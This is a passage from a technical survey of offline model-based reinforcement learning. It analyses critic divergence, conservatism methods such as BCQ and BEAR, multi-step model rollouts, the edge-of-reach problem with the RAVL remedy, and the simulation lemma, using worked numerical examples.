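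The smallest example has one weight, w. Suppose the critic's value is w for a recorded action and 2w for the action the policy takes next, perhaps because that action applies twice the force. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.99 and w = 1, the critic's value for the recorded action is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

Training raises the recorded action's value towards the target. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises it from 1 to 1.098. But this also raises the value of the next action, so the target moves from 1.98 to 2.17 and the gap widens from 0.98 to 1.08. Each further update increases the recorded action's value and the target by 9.8%. After 100 updates, the recorded action's value is about 11,500.

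The error grows without limit when raising the recorded value by 1 raises the next action's value by more than 1/γ, or about 1.01 at γ = 0.99, because the target then rises faster than the value being updated toward it. If the next action's value rose only half as much as the recorded value, the same procedure would converge to the correct value of 0.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this process self-excitation and extend the condition to whole datasets. They use a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. Let G(X, X) collect these numbers for all pairs of recorded inputs, and let G(X*, X) do the same between the policy's next actions and the recorded inputs. Each small update with step size η then multiplies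 the list of one-step errors by I + ηA, where I is the identity matrix and

A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X).

The errors grow without limit if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, meaning that some pattern of errors reinforces itself. With one recorded transition, this reduces to the condition in the example. The analysis assumes that the policy's actions and the relative sizes of the kernel's entries have stabilized. Yue and colleagues observed both in their D4RL experiments, where the policy's actions had also moved to the edge of the permitted range, which is often far from the data.

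Their measure predicted divergence well. When they varied γ, the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose values eventually passed a million. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that one divided by the error falls linearly to zero, where the error becomes infinite. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, when training collapsed. With a three-layer network and Adam, a more common optimiser, values grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps.

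Yue and colleagues left target networks and limits on the policy out of this analysis, so practical methods will not follow these curves exactly. The broader problem is called the deadly triad, the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation (such as a neural network) and data from a different policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective, because the target changes with the estimate. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used a similar analysis to design an algorithm that stays stable without target networks or a second critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) found that a separate target network and less overestimation greatly reduced instability in deep Q-learning but did not remove it.

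Yue and colleagues propose layer normalisation as a remedy. It rescales the signals inside the critic at each layer, which limits how far training on recorded actions can raise the values of actions far from them. It prevented divergence even when training used only 1% of a dataset's transitions, where earlier methods failed.

Even when layer normalisation keeps values from diverging, errors can still add up along a path and make those values inaccurate. In Park and colleagues' combination-lock test, the networks used both layer normalisation and double Q-learning, but one-step learning still accumulated large value errors.

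### Explicit conservatism and its cost

Most offline methods handle out-of-sample actions through explicit conservatism, and some do this by restricting the actions the policy may take. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset. A second network can adjust each proposal within a fixed range, and the policy takes the resulting action with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data if it uses a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning if it uses many proposals and an unlimited range.

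Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a table-based version of the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The proof requires a deterministic environment and a dataset that includes an action taken from every state it reaches, unless the episode ends there. The resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. In their experiments, the neural-network version had stable value estimates and matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task.

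Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ's restriction too tight. If the data comes from a nearly random policy, staying close to that policy means acting almost randomly. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), allows any action that the data-collecting policy would take with reasonable probability, even if the action rarely appears in the data. On medium-quality data, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ, which often performed about as well as plain imitation. BEAR also learned from both random and near-optimal data, while BCQ failed on random data. But BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

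A second form of conservatism lowers the critic's values. Some methods push down the values of actions that are rare in the data, and others train several critics and use a low estimate among them. A third form is common in methods with a world model. It subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward,

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is usually the disagreement within an ensemble of models and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

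All of these can rule out or undervalue good actions. Kumar and colleagues include this effect in their error bound for restricted policies. Let α be the most that the restriction can lower any single target computed from the optimal values. The loss in value can be as large as α/(1 − γ), because it accumulates over time just as one-step errors do. Loosening the restriction reduces α but allows more actions whose values the critic has to extrapolate. Yue and colleagues add that practitioners have to find the right balance by hand for each task.

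Penalties accumulate in the same way. At γ = 0.99, a constant penalty of 0.1 per step lowers a policy's value by 10. Suppose an unfamiliar policy would earn 0.05 more per step than the policy in the data, a gain of 5 in discounted value. With the penalty, its estimated value is 5 lower than that of the policy in the data, so the agent keeps to the recorded behaviour.

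## What does an H-step model rollout change in the target?

Unlike explicit conservatism, a model rollout makes the target depend less on the critic, by replacing part of the critic's estimate with predicted rewards.

### Unrolling the one-step target

Call the next state s₁ and the policy's action there a₁. The one-step target is then r₁ + γ Q(s₁, a₁). But Q(s₁, a₁) has a one-step target of its own, r₂ + γ Q(s₂, a₂), and putting this in its place gives

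r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² Q(s₂, a₂).

After H − 1 such substitutions, with a world model supplying the states and rewards, the target is

y_H = r̂₁ + γ r̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q(ŝ_H, π(ŝ_H)).

The hats mark predictions. The last term is the terminal bootstrap, the only place where the critic still enters. (Some papers start counting after a recorded reward, so their H = 0 is the ordinary one-step target.)

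The same formula can use recorded rewards, as in the 64-step targets that Park, Frans and colleagues used on the combination lock. But from the second step on, the data-collecting policy chose the actions that led to those rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that this makes it unclear which policy the learned values describe. A model rollout avoids this problem because the policy under training chooses the actions.

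If the episode ends before step H, the target omits the terminal bootstrap and includes only predicted rewards. Ni and colleagues keep the bootstrap when a rollout stops for any other reason, such as a time limit, because the rewards would have continued. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman et al., 2018) also trains the model to predict termination and weights each later term by the probability that the episode is still running.

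With a perfect model, the only error in y_H is γ^H times the critic's error at the final state. In terms of the one-step errors e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, whose discounted sum is the critic's value error, this is

γ^H e_H + γ^(H+1) e_(H+1) + …

An H-step rollout removes the first H one-step errors from the target and leaves the others unchanged. In the earlier chain of three states, the one-step errors were 0, 0 and 3. A two-step rollout from the first state removes only the two zeros, so its target, 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 8 = 9.28, is as wrong as the one-step target. A three-step rollout reaches the end of the episode and gives the correct value, 6.85.

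### How much weight the critic keeps

The weight γ^H of the terminal bootstrap depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Rollout length H | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 256 | below 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 512 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

At γ = 0.99, which Ni and colleagues use, the critic's weight in the target, γ^H, halves about every 69 steps. At γ = 0.999, halving takes about 693 steps. At γ = 0.9999, which Xu and colleagues chose for long robotics tasks, the critic keeps 95% of its weight even after a 512-step rollout. A rollout must therefore be long relative to 1/(1 − γ) to reduce the critic's weight substantially.

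Suppose a policy earns 1 per step forever, so its true value at γ = 0.99 is 100, and the critic's estimate is 150 in every state. With a perfect model, the one-step target is 149.5 and the ten-step target is 145.2. Rollouts of 64, 256 and 512 steps give targets of 126.3, 103.8 and 100.3. Ten steps of correct rewards remove only about 10% of the overestimate because most of the policy's value lies further ahead.

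### Model-based value expansion

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this use of a learned model in critic training. They wanted agents to learn from fewer interactions with the environment, and their agent could keep collecting data. They added the method to DDPG and supplied the true reward function, so the model had to predict only states. Training repeats the following steps:

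1. The agent acts with some added exploration and stores its transitions.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next state from these transitions.
3. Starting from sampled transitions, a slowly updated copy of the actor runs in the model for H steps.
4. The algorithm adds up the discounted rewards along each rollout, adds the terminal value from a delayed copy of the critic, and moves the critic towards the result.
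5. It discards the rollouts, because the policy that produced them is about to change.

Feinberg and colleagues expect the most benefit where rewards are frequent. If a rollout contains no reward, its target is just the discounted value of a later state.

Their error theorem compares mean squared errors, averaged over the states where rollouts start:

error of y_H ≤ c₁² d² + (1 + c₂ d) γ^(2H) × (critic's error where the rollouts end).

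Here d² is an upper limit on the average squared distance between predicted and real states at any depth up to H. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how sharply rewards and values change between nearby states. The factor γ^(2H) is the terminal weight squared, since the errors are squared. Neither constant grows with H, but d usually does, because it has to cover the deepest and least accurate predictions.

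The printed proof contains a slip. Squaring the total error produces a mixed term, the product of the model's error and the critic's, which shrinks only as γ^H, but the proof gives it the factor γ^(2H). A version in root-mean-square (RMS) errors avoids the problem:

RMS error of y_H ≤ RMS error of the predicted reward sum + γ^H × RMS error of the terminal value.

The terminal value can be wrong because the critic misjudges the predicted final state or because the model has predicted the wrong state.

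In the main experiment, Feinberg and colleagues compared the method with plain DDPG on versions of HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, with four runs per setting. With H = 10, the method learned faster than DDPG on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The same kind of model was too inaccurate on Walker2d, so they reduced H to 3, and the gain over DDPG was smaller. These results support short rollouts for agents that can still collect data.

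### A bound for backups along a rollout

For a deterministic model and policy, Ni and colleagues derive an error bound for one-step backups that run backwards along a rollout. Let ε be the size of the critic's error at the final state, whose value is not updated. The target one step earlier is then wrong by at most γε. Training may miss that target by up to δ, so the error in the critic's new value is at most δ + γε. The next step back multiplies this bound by γ and adds a new fitting error.

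Numbering the fitting errors from the start of the rollout, H backups give

error at the start ≤ δ₀ + γ δ₁ + … + γ^(H−1) δ_(H−1) + γ^H ε.

If all the fitting errors equal δ, the right-hand side becomes

δ/(1 − γ) + γ^H × (ε − δ/(1 − γ)).

A longer rollout lowers this bound only if ε is larger than δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 50, the bound is 46.2 for 10 steps, 31.0 for 64, 13.1 for 256 and 10.2 for 512. It cannot fall below 10 because the fitting errors add up.

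The bound limits the size of the error but not its sign, so it does not by itself show that rollouts reduce overestimation. Ni and colleagues expect the terminal bootstrap to be too high more often than too low, because the policy favours actions with high estimates, but this tendency is not part of the proof.

A more serious limitation is that the bound measures error against the policy's value inside the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot stays upright after a risky leap, a critic that reproduces this prediction perfectly has no error by this measure. To bound the critic's error in the real environment, we have to add the gap between the policy's value there and its value in the model.

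### Adding the model's error

Ni and colleagues prove a general limit on that gap. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, a policy's expected return in the model and in reality can differ by at most

2 r_max/(1 − γ)² × (average distance between the model's predictions and reality).

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying this distance is 20,000. An average distance of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of 200, the largest possible between returns that all lie between −100 and 100. The allowed gap is even larger for deterministic predictions, because their distance is 1 whenever they are not exactly right.

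Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a more informative bound for an H-step target. They take the rewards as known and compare the target under the learned model with the target under the true dynamics:

difference ≤ K × (γ w₀ + γ² w₁ + … + γ^H w_(H−1)).

For deterministic predictions, w_t is the average distance between the predicted and the real next state, measured t steps along the policy's real path. K is the maximum rate at which the estimated values change with the state. If every w is 0.01 and K is 10, the difference is at most 0.95 for ten steps and 9.1 for 256 steps. The formula contains only one-step prediction errors. K accounts for how they compound, and it is large if small differences between states grow quickly inside the model.

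The total error of y_H is at most the error from the model plus γ^H times the critic's error at the states the policy would actually reach. As H grows, the model's part of this bound rises and the critic's part falls.

Buckman and colleagues use an undiscounted chain of 100 steps to show how badly model errors can distort the target. With a perfect model, value expansion learned the values from a fifth of the samples that one-step learning needed. When the model jumped to a random state 10% of the time, the estimates diverged.

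### The critic's error at the end of the rollout

Feinberg and colleagues' theorem and Ni and colleagues' bound both multiply γ^H by the critic's error at the last imagined state. The critic may be much less accurate there than at the recorded states where rollouts start. As the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, its rollouts end in states the data covers poorly. Feinberg and colleagues say that a critic trained on arbitrary data is rarely as accurate on imagined states as on its training states.

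Suppose the model is perfect and the critic's typical error is E₀ where rollouts start and E_H where they end. The terminal bootstrap contributes an error of γ^H E_H, which is smaller than E₀ only if

E_H < γ^(−H) × E₀.

At γ = 0.99 and H = 5, γ^(−H) is 1.05. If the critic's error is more than about 5% larger after five steps than at the start, the five-step target is worse than the critic's existing estimate, even when every predicted reward is correct. The error can be 11% larger after ten steps, 1.9 times as large after 64, and 13 times as large after 256 before the target becomes worse than the existing estimate.

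Whether a rollout reduces the target's error therefore depends on how the critic's error grows along it. If the critic's error grows by more than about 1% per step without limit, no rollout is long enough to do so. A short rollout can also increase the target's error when a much longer one would reduce it. For example, if the critic's error jumps tenfold within ten steps and then stays level, a ten-step target has nine times the original error, but a target from any rollout of 230 steps or more has less error than the original estimate.

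Feinberg and colleagues address this by also training the critic on the imagined states. The target for a state t steps into the rollout combines the remaining H − t rewards with the terminal bootstrap, which has weight γ^(H−t). (Their printed loss has γ^H at every position, but their algorithm implies γ^(H−t).) They call this the TD-k trick, where TD stands for temporal difference, another name for bootstrapped learning.

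The test used HalfCheetah with the real simulator in place of the learned model, so there was no model error. Longer rollouts kept improving performance with the trick, though by less and less, but without it performance got worse once H passed a certain point. Since all the predicted rewards were correct, the harm must have come from the critic's values at states it had not trained on.

The remedy still leaves the last state of each rollout without a target, so it relies on that state resembling others that appear earlier in some rollout.

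### Explicit targets and stored rollout steps

Many methods with a world model store the individual steps of each rollout and train the critic on them with one-step targets, as if the steps were recorded transitions. These methods never compute y_H. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls this "Dyna"-style data augmentation, after an early method, and contrasts it with value expansion, which the paper's own method uses.

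*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026), a successor that learns from camera images, also computes explicit targets, with rollouts of more than 100 steps. Its model predicts the result of n actions at once, so a rollout of H predictions covers Hn steps. It trains a state-value network on states chosen at random along the rollout. In the target for the state reached after k predictions, the terminal bootstrap has weight γ^((H−k)n). The network that ranks candidate actions still bootstraps after a single prediction, but it uses the state-value network trained on the long rollouts.

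Ni and colleagues motivate their method with the H-step formula but train on single stored steps, so the critic's weight in each target is 0.99 regardless of rollout length. The H-step formula describes the result only after H backups have carried the rewards from the end of the rollout to its start.

An H-step target also assumes that the current policy would still choose the stored actions. On most tasks the buffer can hold 40 million steps, enough to keep every rollout while the policy keeps changing. A one-step target stays valid for an old rollout because the current policy chooses the next action. But the later rewards in that rollout followed the old policy's actions, so they may not reflect the value of the action the current policy would choose.

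The weight γ^H applies only to the state where a rollout starts. A state near the end has few predicted rewards left before the bootstrap, and the last trained state has just one. Averaged over all H trained positions, the weight is

γ (1 − γ^H) / (H (1 − γ)).

| Rollout length H | Weight at the start | Average over positions | Weight at the last trained state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
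| 256 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

At 256 steps, the average weight is more than four times the weight at the start. This also applies to explicit targets if the critic trains on every position. For stored steps, it describes the critic's influence once the backups are complete.

Fitting errors accumulate less with explicit targets. Suppose the model is perfect and each fit leaves the critic's value δ above its target. With one-step backups, the overestimate can grow to 100δ at γ = 0.99. With explicit targets at every position, and states that appear equally often at each one, it settles at δ/(1 − w), where w is the average weight on the bootstrapped value. This is about 19δ for ten-step rollouts and 1.6δ for 256-step ones.

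Feinberg and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly, and explicit targets did better than a buffer of imagined transitions on all three of their tasks. They suspected that the stored data was out of date and that the extra updates on it overtrained the actor. Three tasks with short rollouts are weak evidence that explicit targets are better in general, and Ni and colleagues' later results with stored steps are evidence against it.

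Methods that store rollout steps usually mix them with recorded steps. On 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, Ni and colleagues gave recorded steps 50% or 80% of the weight in the training loss. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when rollout steps make up a fraction β of the data, the critic's bias can in the worst case reach at least γβ/(1 − γ) times the model's error, apart from a term for the limited real data. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 50, but the worst-case bias is still small if the model is accurate.

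## Why can short rollouts cause overestimation even with a perfect model?

The last state of a rollout gets no target of its own. This usually does little harm, because other rollouts pass through the same state, or a similar one, at an earlier step. But some states are so far from the dataset that a rollout can reach them only with its last step. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls these "edge-of-reach" states and shows that they can ruin training even when every predicted state and reward is correct.

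### States that enter targets but never get one

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most one position per step, and the dataset covers positions 0 to 3. Rollouts start from recorded positions and last three steps. Two of them might be

3 → 4 → 5 → 6 and 1 → 2 → 3 → 4.

Cut into single steps, they give the critic six transitions:

| Rollout | Position whose value the critic trains | Position whose value enters the target |
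|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 |
| First | 4 | 5 |
| First | 5 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |

Position 4 ends the second rollout, but the first rollout passes through it, so the critic trains on it. Position 6 appears only in the right-hand column. The critic could train on it only if a rollout reached it within two steps, which no policy can do from position 3, so adding more rollouts would not help. Position 7 is harmless because no rollout reaches it, so no target uses its value.

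A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step H of a rollout and no policy can reach it earlier. The printed definition leaves out step 0, but it should count as earlier because the critic trains on starting states too. If transitions are random, almost any state might turn up early by chance, so Sims and colleagues require only that the probability density of reaching the state earlier be below a small threshold. Critics also generalise between similar states, so the dangerous end states are those unlike any the critic has trained on.

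The problem closely resembles that of out-of-sample actions, except that the critic lacks training on the state rather than the action. The current policy chooses the actions in a rollout, so the critic does train on those. Sims and colleagues argue that researchers overlooked the problem because the theory assumed full-length rollouts, while in practice they cut rollouts to a few steps to limit model error.

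### Why the policy heads for the edge

The actor avoids position 6 if the critic's value for it is too low, but if the value is too high, backups raise the values of positions 5, 4 and 3 in turn, and the actor learns to move right. More rollouts then end at position 6, so more targets contain its inflated value. Because the rollouts stop there, they don't correct the estimate as an agent in the real corridor would by continuing from position 6.

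Sims and colleagues show that an error ε at the last state adds at most γ^(H−t) ε to the error at step t. Ni and colleagues' bound for backups along a rollout extends this result. Both results assume a fixed ε, but Ni and colleagues point out that the value of an untrained end state can drift because it depends on the same network weights as the trained values. The errors at the two ends of a rollout can then increase each other.

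### An illustration of the feedback

An invented example shows why this kind of failure can be abrupt. A policy earns 1 per step forever, so with γ = 0.99 the true value of every state is 100. The model is perfect. The critic trains only on the states where rollouts start, and its shared weights always put the value of the end state at 1.02 times the value of the start state. If the start state's value is Q, its target is

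(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) + 1.02 γ^H Q.

The first term is the sum of the H correct rewards. Training settles where Q equals its own target, which gives

Q = [(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)] / (1 − 1.02 γ^H).

| Rollout length H | Value at which training settles (true value 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | none, grows without limit |
| 2 | about 6,700 |
| 3 | 288 |
| 5 | 163 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 64 | 102 |

With one-step rollouts, each full backup multiplies the value by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 and adds 1. Starting from the correct value of 100, the estimate passes 10 billion after about 1,800 backups. With two-step rollouts the multiplier is 0.9997, so the value stays bounded but is still far too high.

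The value estimates explode because every increase in the start value also raises the end value. If the end value stayed fixed at 102, which is 2% too high, one-step rollouts would give a start value of 101.98, and the error would be harmless.

Values stay finite only if the ratio of the end value to the start value is below γ^(−H), which is 1.010 for one step, 1.020 for two, 1.106 for ten and 1.90 for 64. The one-step limit is the same 1/γ condition as in the earlier example of a critic with a single weight. Real critics do not keep this ratio constant, so the numbers in the table are not predictions. But they show that one extra rollout step, or a slight change in how the critic generalises, can determine whether the bias stays moderate or grows without bound.

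### Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

Penalties for model uncertainty were meant to protect against model errors. If those errors were the only problem, a perfect model would need no penalty and should give the best results.

Sims and colleagues tested this by running the rollouts in the real simulator and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The true dynamics leave no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero. The table compares these results with MOBILE's, a leading method that penalises disagreement between targets computed with different models in an ensemble. All scores are normalised D4RL scores, and those with the true dynamics are averages over six runs.

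| Dataset | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

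With a perfect model, the agent learned almost nothing on four of the six Hopper and Walker2d datasets and did poorly on a fifth. In the first version of the paper, Sims, Lu and Teh (2024) also tested the random datasets, using MOPO, an early penalty-based method, as the comparison. The score fell from 31.7 to 9.5 on Hopper and from 7.4 to −0.4 on Walker2d, but only from 38.5 to 35.2 on HalfCheetah.

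The agents that failed already used the lower of two critics' values in their targets, as TD3 does, so this correction was too weak to stop the collapse.

HalfCheetah suffered much less, and Sims and colleagues do not explain why. Rollout length may be part of the answer. For their own method they chose five-step rollouts on HalfCheetah and one-step rollouts on most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, and in the illustration five steps are enough to turn an explosion into a moderate bias. (The printed scores with the true dynamics for HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay are identical, including their standard deviations, so one may be a copying mistake.)

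The collapse can also happen with an imperfect model. In another test on Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight. A method that depends on its model's uncertainty can therefore get worse as the model improves.

Sims and colleagues conclude that all existing methods with uncertainty penalties would fail in this way, because without the penalty they reduce to the same procedure. This conclusion is too broad, because MOReL, one of the first of these methods, could use rollouts of up to 500 steps, as Ni and colleagues note. At γ = 0.99, the terminal bootstrap of a 500-step rollout has a weight below 0.01, so a collapse with short rollouts is weak evidence of how MOReL would perform with a perfect model.

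### Correcting 0.4% of the states

The true-dynamics test rules out model error as the cause of the collapse, but it does not show that edge-of-reach states are responsible. To test whether they are, Sims and colleagues built a small environment where they could correct only those states.

The agent is a point on a plane, and each action moves it a short distance. Episodes start in a square around the origin and last 30 steps. The reward falls exponentially with distance from a fixed goal. The agent trains with soft actor-critic on the true dynamics, but each rollout lasts only ten steps. The edge-of-reach states, which take all ten steps to reach, form a band around the square.

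Training went through three phases:

1. For about 25 epochs, the agent followed the reward and improved.
2. From then until about epoch 160, it increasingly aimed for states and actions it had not tried, whose values happened to be too high, and its performance fell.
3. After that, its rollouts reached the band. The values grew without limit and performance collapsed.

Under the final policy, the agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. The decline began before the agent reached any edge-of-reach state. In the second phase, though, the agent could still correct the values of many overvalued actions by trying them, which it could not do at the edge.

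Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with one change. Whenever a target used the value of an edge-of-reach state, they replaced the critic's estimate with the true value. This affected only 0.4% of the states over training, yet the values stayed stable and the agent learned a successful policy. In this environment, the critic's errors at edge-of-reach states were therefore necessary for the collapse. Sims and colleagues did not report the same experiment on the D4RL tasks, which would have been stronger evidence about practical methods.

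### Rewards too small to explain the values

The evidence from D4RL with a learned model is indirect. Without a penalty, the critic's values on Walker2d medium-expert grew exponentially and passed 10 billion. If false rewards predicted by the model had caused this, they would have to be around 100 million per step at γ = 0.99.

They were nowhere near that. Sims and colleagues compared the average reward per step in the model with the average under the true dynamics:

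| Dataset | Reward in the model | Reward under the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A steady reward of 3.96 per step has a discounted value of 396, so the rest of a value estimate in the billions can only have come from bootstrapping.

This comparison does not rule out the model as a source of harm, because a model can also predict states that do not exist. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2020) describes this problem for agents that can still act in the environment. An imperfect model may produce states the agent cannot visit or rarely visits, so their values stay arbitrary. If the agent moves the values of real states towards these "hallucinated" values, it can learn a bad policy even when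 the predicted rewards are accurate.

Their remedy was to run the model backwards from observed states and use multi-step targets, so that every target bootstraps from the value of an observed state. In an environment designed to expose the problem, this method succeeded where three other ways of using an imperfect model failed. In the true-dynamics test of Sims and colleagues, by contrast, every state was real, and some values went untrained only because the rollouts stopped too early. With an imperfect model and short rollouts, both problems can occur at once.

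If model errors were not the main problem on D4RL, something else must explain why uncertainty penalties worked. Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalties accidentally reduced overestimation at edge-of-reach states. Models tend to disagree more far from the dataset, where these states also lie, so the penalty makes paths to them less attractive. To test this, they compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among an ensemble of critics, which is high for states the critics have not trained on. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These moderate correlations are consistent with the explanation, but the penalties may have other effects too.

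### A pessimistic value at the end of the rollout

Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which keeps the short rollouts and drops the penalty on model uncertainty. Its target has the same form as TD3's but uses the lowest value from a larger ensemble of critics.

The critics have trained on the states that rollouts often visit, so their estimates there tend to agree and the minimum is close to the average. At edge-of-reach states they have only extrapolated, so their estimates differ more and the minimum is much lower than the average. RAVL therefore applies most of its pessimism at edge-of-reach states, where it is needed, without having to identify them. In the two-dimensional environment, the critics' estimates did differ much more at the edge, and RAVL performed about as well as inserting the true values.

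RAVL uses 30 critics on the Hopper medium-expert dataset and ten on the other D4RL locomotion datasets. Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates has less effect when their errors are correlated, so RAVL adds a term to the training loss that keeps the critics different from one another. Adding critics takes little extra time because they run in parallel. An ensemble of 100 took only about 1% longer than an ensemble of two.

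Sims and colleagues ran RAVL with both kinds of dynamics. Averaging their scores over the nine datasets in the true-dynamics table gives:

| Method | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE (no penalty with the true dynamics) | 96.7 | 38.5 |
| RAVL | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL had a small advantage in the true-dynamics test because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of its diversity term for each dataset. MOBILE's penalty was zero whatever its weight, so it had nothing comparable to tune. This advantage is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 57 points.

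The perfect model raised RAVL's average by only about two points, probably because the learned models were already accurate enough over rollouts of one to five steps.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over all 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which uses the same kind of critic ensemble without a world model. The world model helped most clearly on HalfCheetah, where RAVL scored 78.7 on the medium dataset and EDAC scored 65.9. On Hopper medium, RAVL scored 90.6 and EDAC scored 101.6. RAVL used one-step rollouts there and gave recorded data half the weight in training, so it differed little from EDAC.

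EDAC and RAVL apply pessimism differently. EDAC trains only on recorded actions, so its critics' estimates differ wherever the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. RAVL also trains on the policy's own actions in the model, so it lets the policy depart much further and lowers values mainly where rollouts end.

RAVL shows that even one-step rollouts can work if the terminal value is pessimistic enough. In the illustration, suppose pessimism lowers the end-state value from 1.02 to 0.98 times the start value. Training then settles at a finite value for every rollout length, but the estimate is too low. It is 34 with one-step rollouts and 84 with ten-step rollouts, while the true value is 100. If the underestimate is larger for actions that lead to unfamiliar but good states, the policy will avoid those actions.

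The degree of pessimism also needs tuning. When the weight of the diversity term increased from 1 to 100, RAVL's score rose from 61.7 to 74.9 on HalfCheetah medium-replay but fell from 78.7 to 72.1 on HalfCheetah medium.

### When edge-of-reach states are absent or rare

This failure occurs only if edge-of-reach states exist and the policy reaches them. If every rollout runs to the end of the episode, its target has no terminal bootstrap, so no untrained value can enter the target. Edge-of-reach states are also absent if the dataset covers every state that a policy could reach, because rollouts can then start from any of those states.

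Real datasets come closer to full coverage when they record varied behaviour. Sims and colleagues tested RAVL's minimum over critics on V-D4RL, a benchmark in which agents learn from camera images. They added the minimum to an existing method and kept that method's uncertainty penalty. The average score rose most, from 26.4 to 31.8, on the four medium and medium-expert datasets, which probably cover fewer states. It rose from 30.2 to 33.3 on the two random datasets and fell from about 59 to 53 on the two medium-replay datasets. Scores varied widely between runs, so this is only modest evidence that the minimum helps more when coverage is lower.

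Varied data does not always prevent overestimation either. With the true dynamics, the score collapsed even on Walker2d medium-replay, which is a varied dataset. A robot's state has many dimensions, so even varied data covers only a small part of the states an untested policy could reach.

If an agent can still act in the environment, it may visit an overvalued state. Doing so adds the state to the data from which rollouts start, so the state is no longer edge-of-reach. Sims and colleagues suggest studying whether edge-of-reach states influence exploration in this setting.

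Longer rollouts are the other remedy, but they rely on more of the model's predictions. Sims and colleagues didn't need a penalty for model error on the D4RL locomotion tasks because the models for those tasks are accurate over a few steps. For less accurate models, they suggest combining RAVL with such a penalty, but they leave open how to balance the two.

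## How wrong are the model's predicted rewards?

Longer rollouts replace the critic's errors with the model's. A world model trains on recorded states, but from the second step of a rollout its input is its own previous prediction. The resulting growth in prediction error is called compounding error, and it has two causes. The environment can amplify small differences. For example, a pole that leans slightly further falls sooner. The model also has to extrapolate as its predictions drift away from the recorded states, so it makes larger new errors at each step.

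### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on the damage is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's value in a model can lie from its value in reality. The general limit by Ni and colleagues quoted earlier is one version. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R, and at every step it puts at most a fraction p of the probability on the wrong next states. Then

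value gap ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ p/(1 − γ)².

With exact rewards, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99. No value can exceed 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing for a model that is 99% right at every step. With p = 0.05, the bound is 495, nearly five times the largest possible gap.

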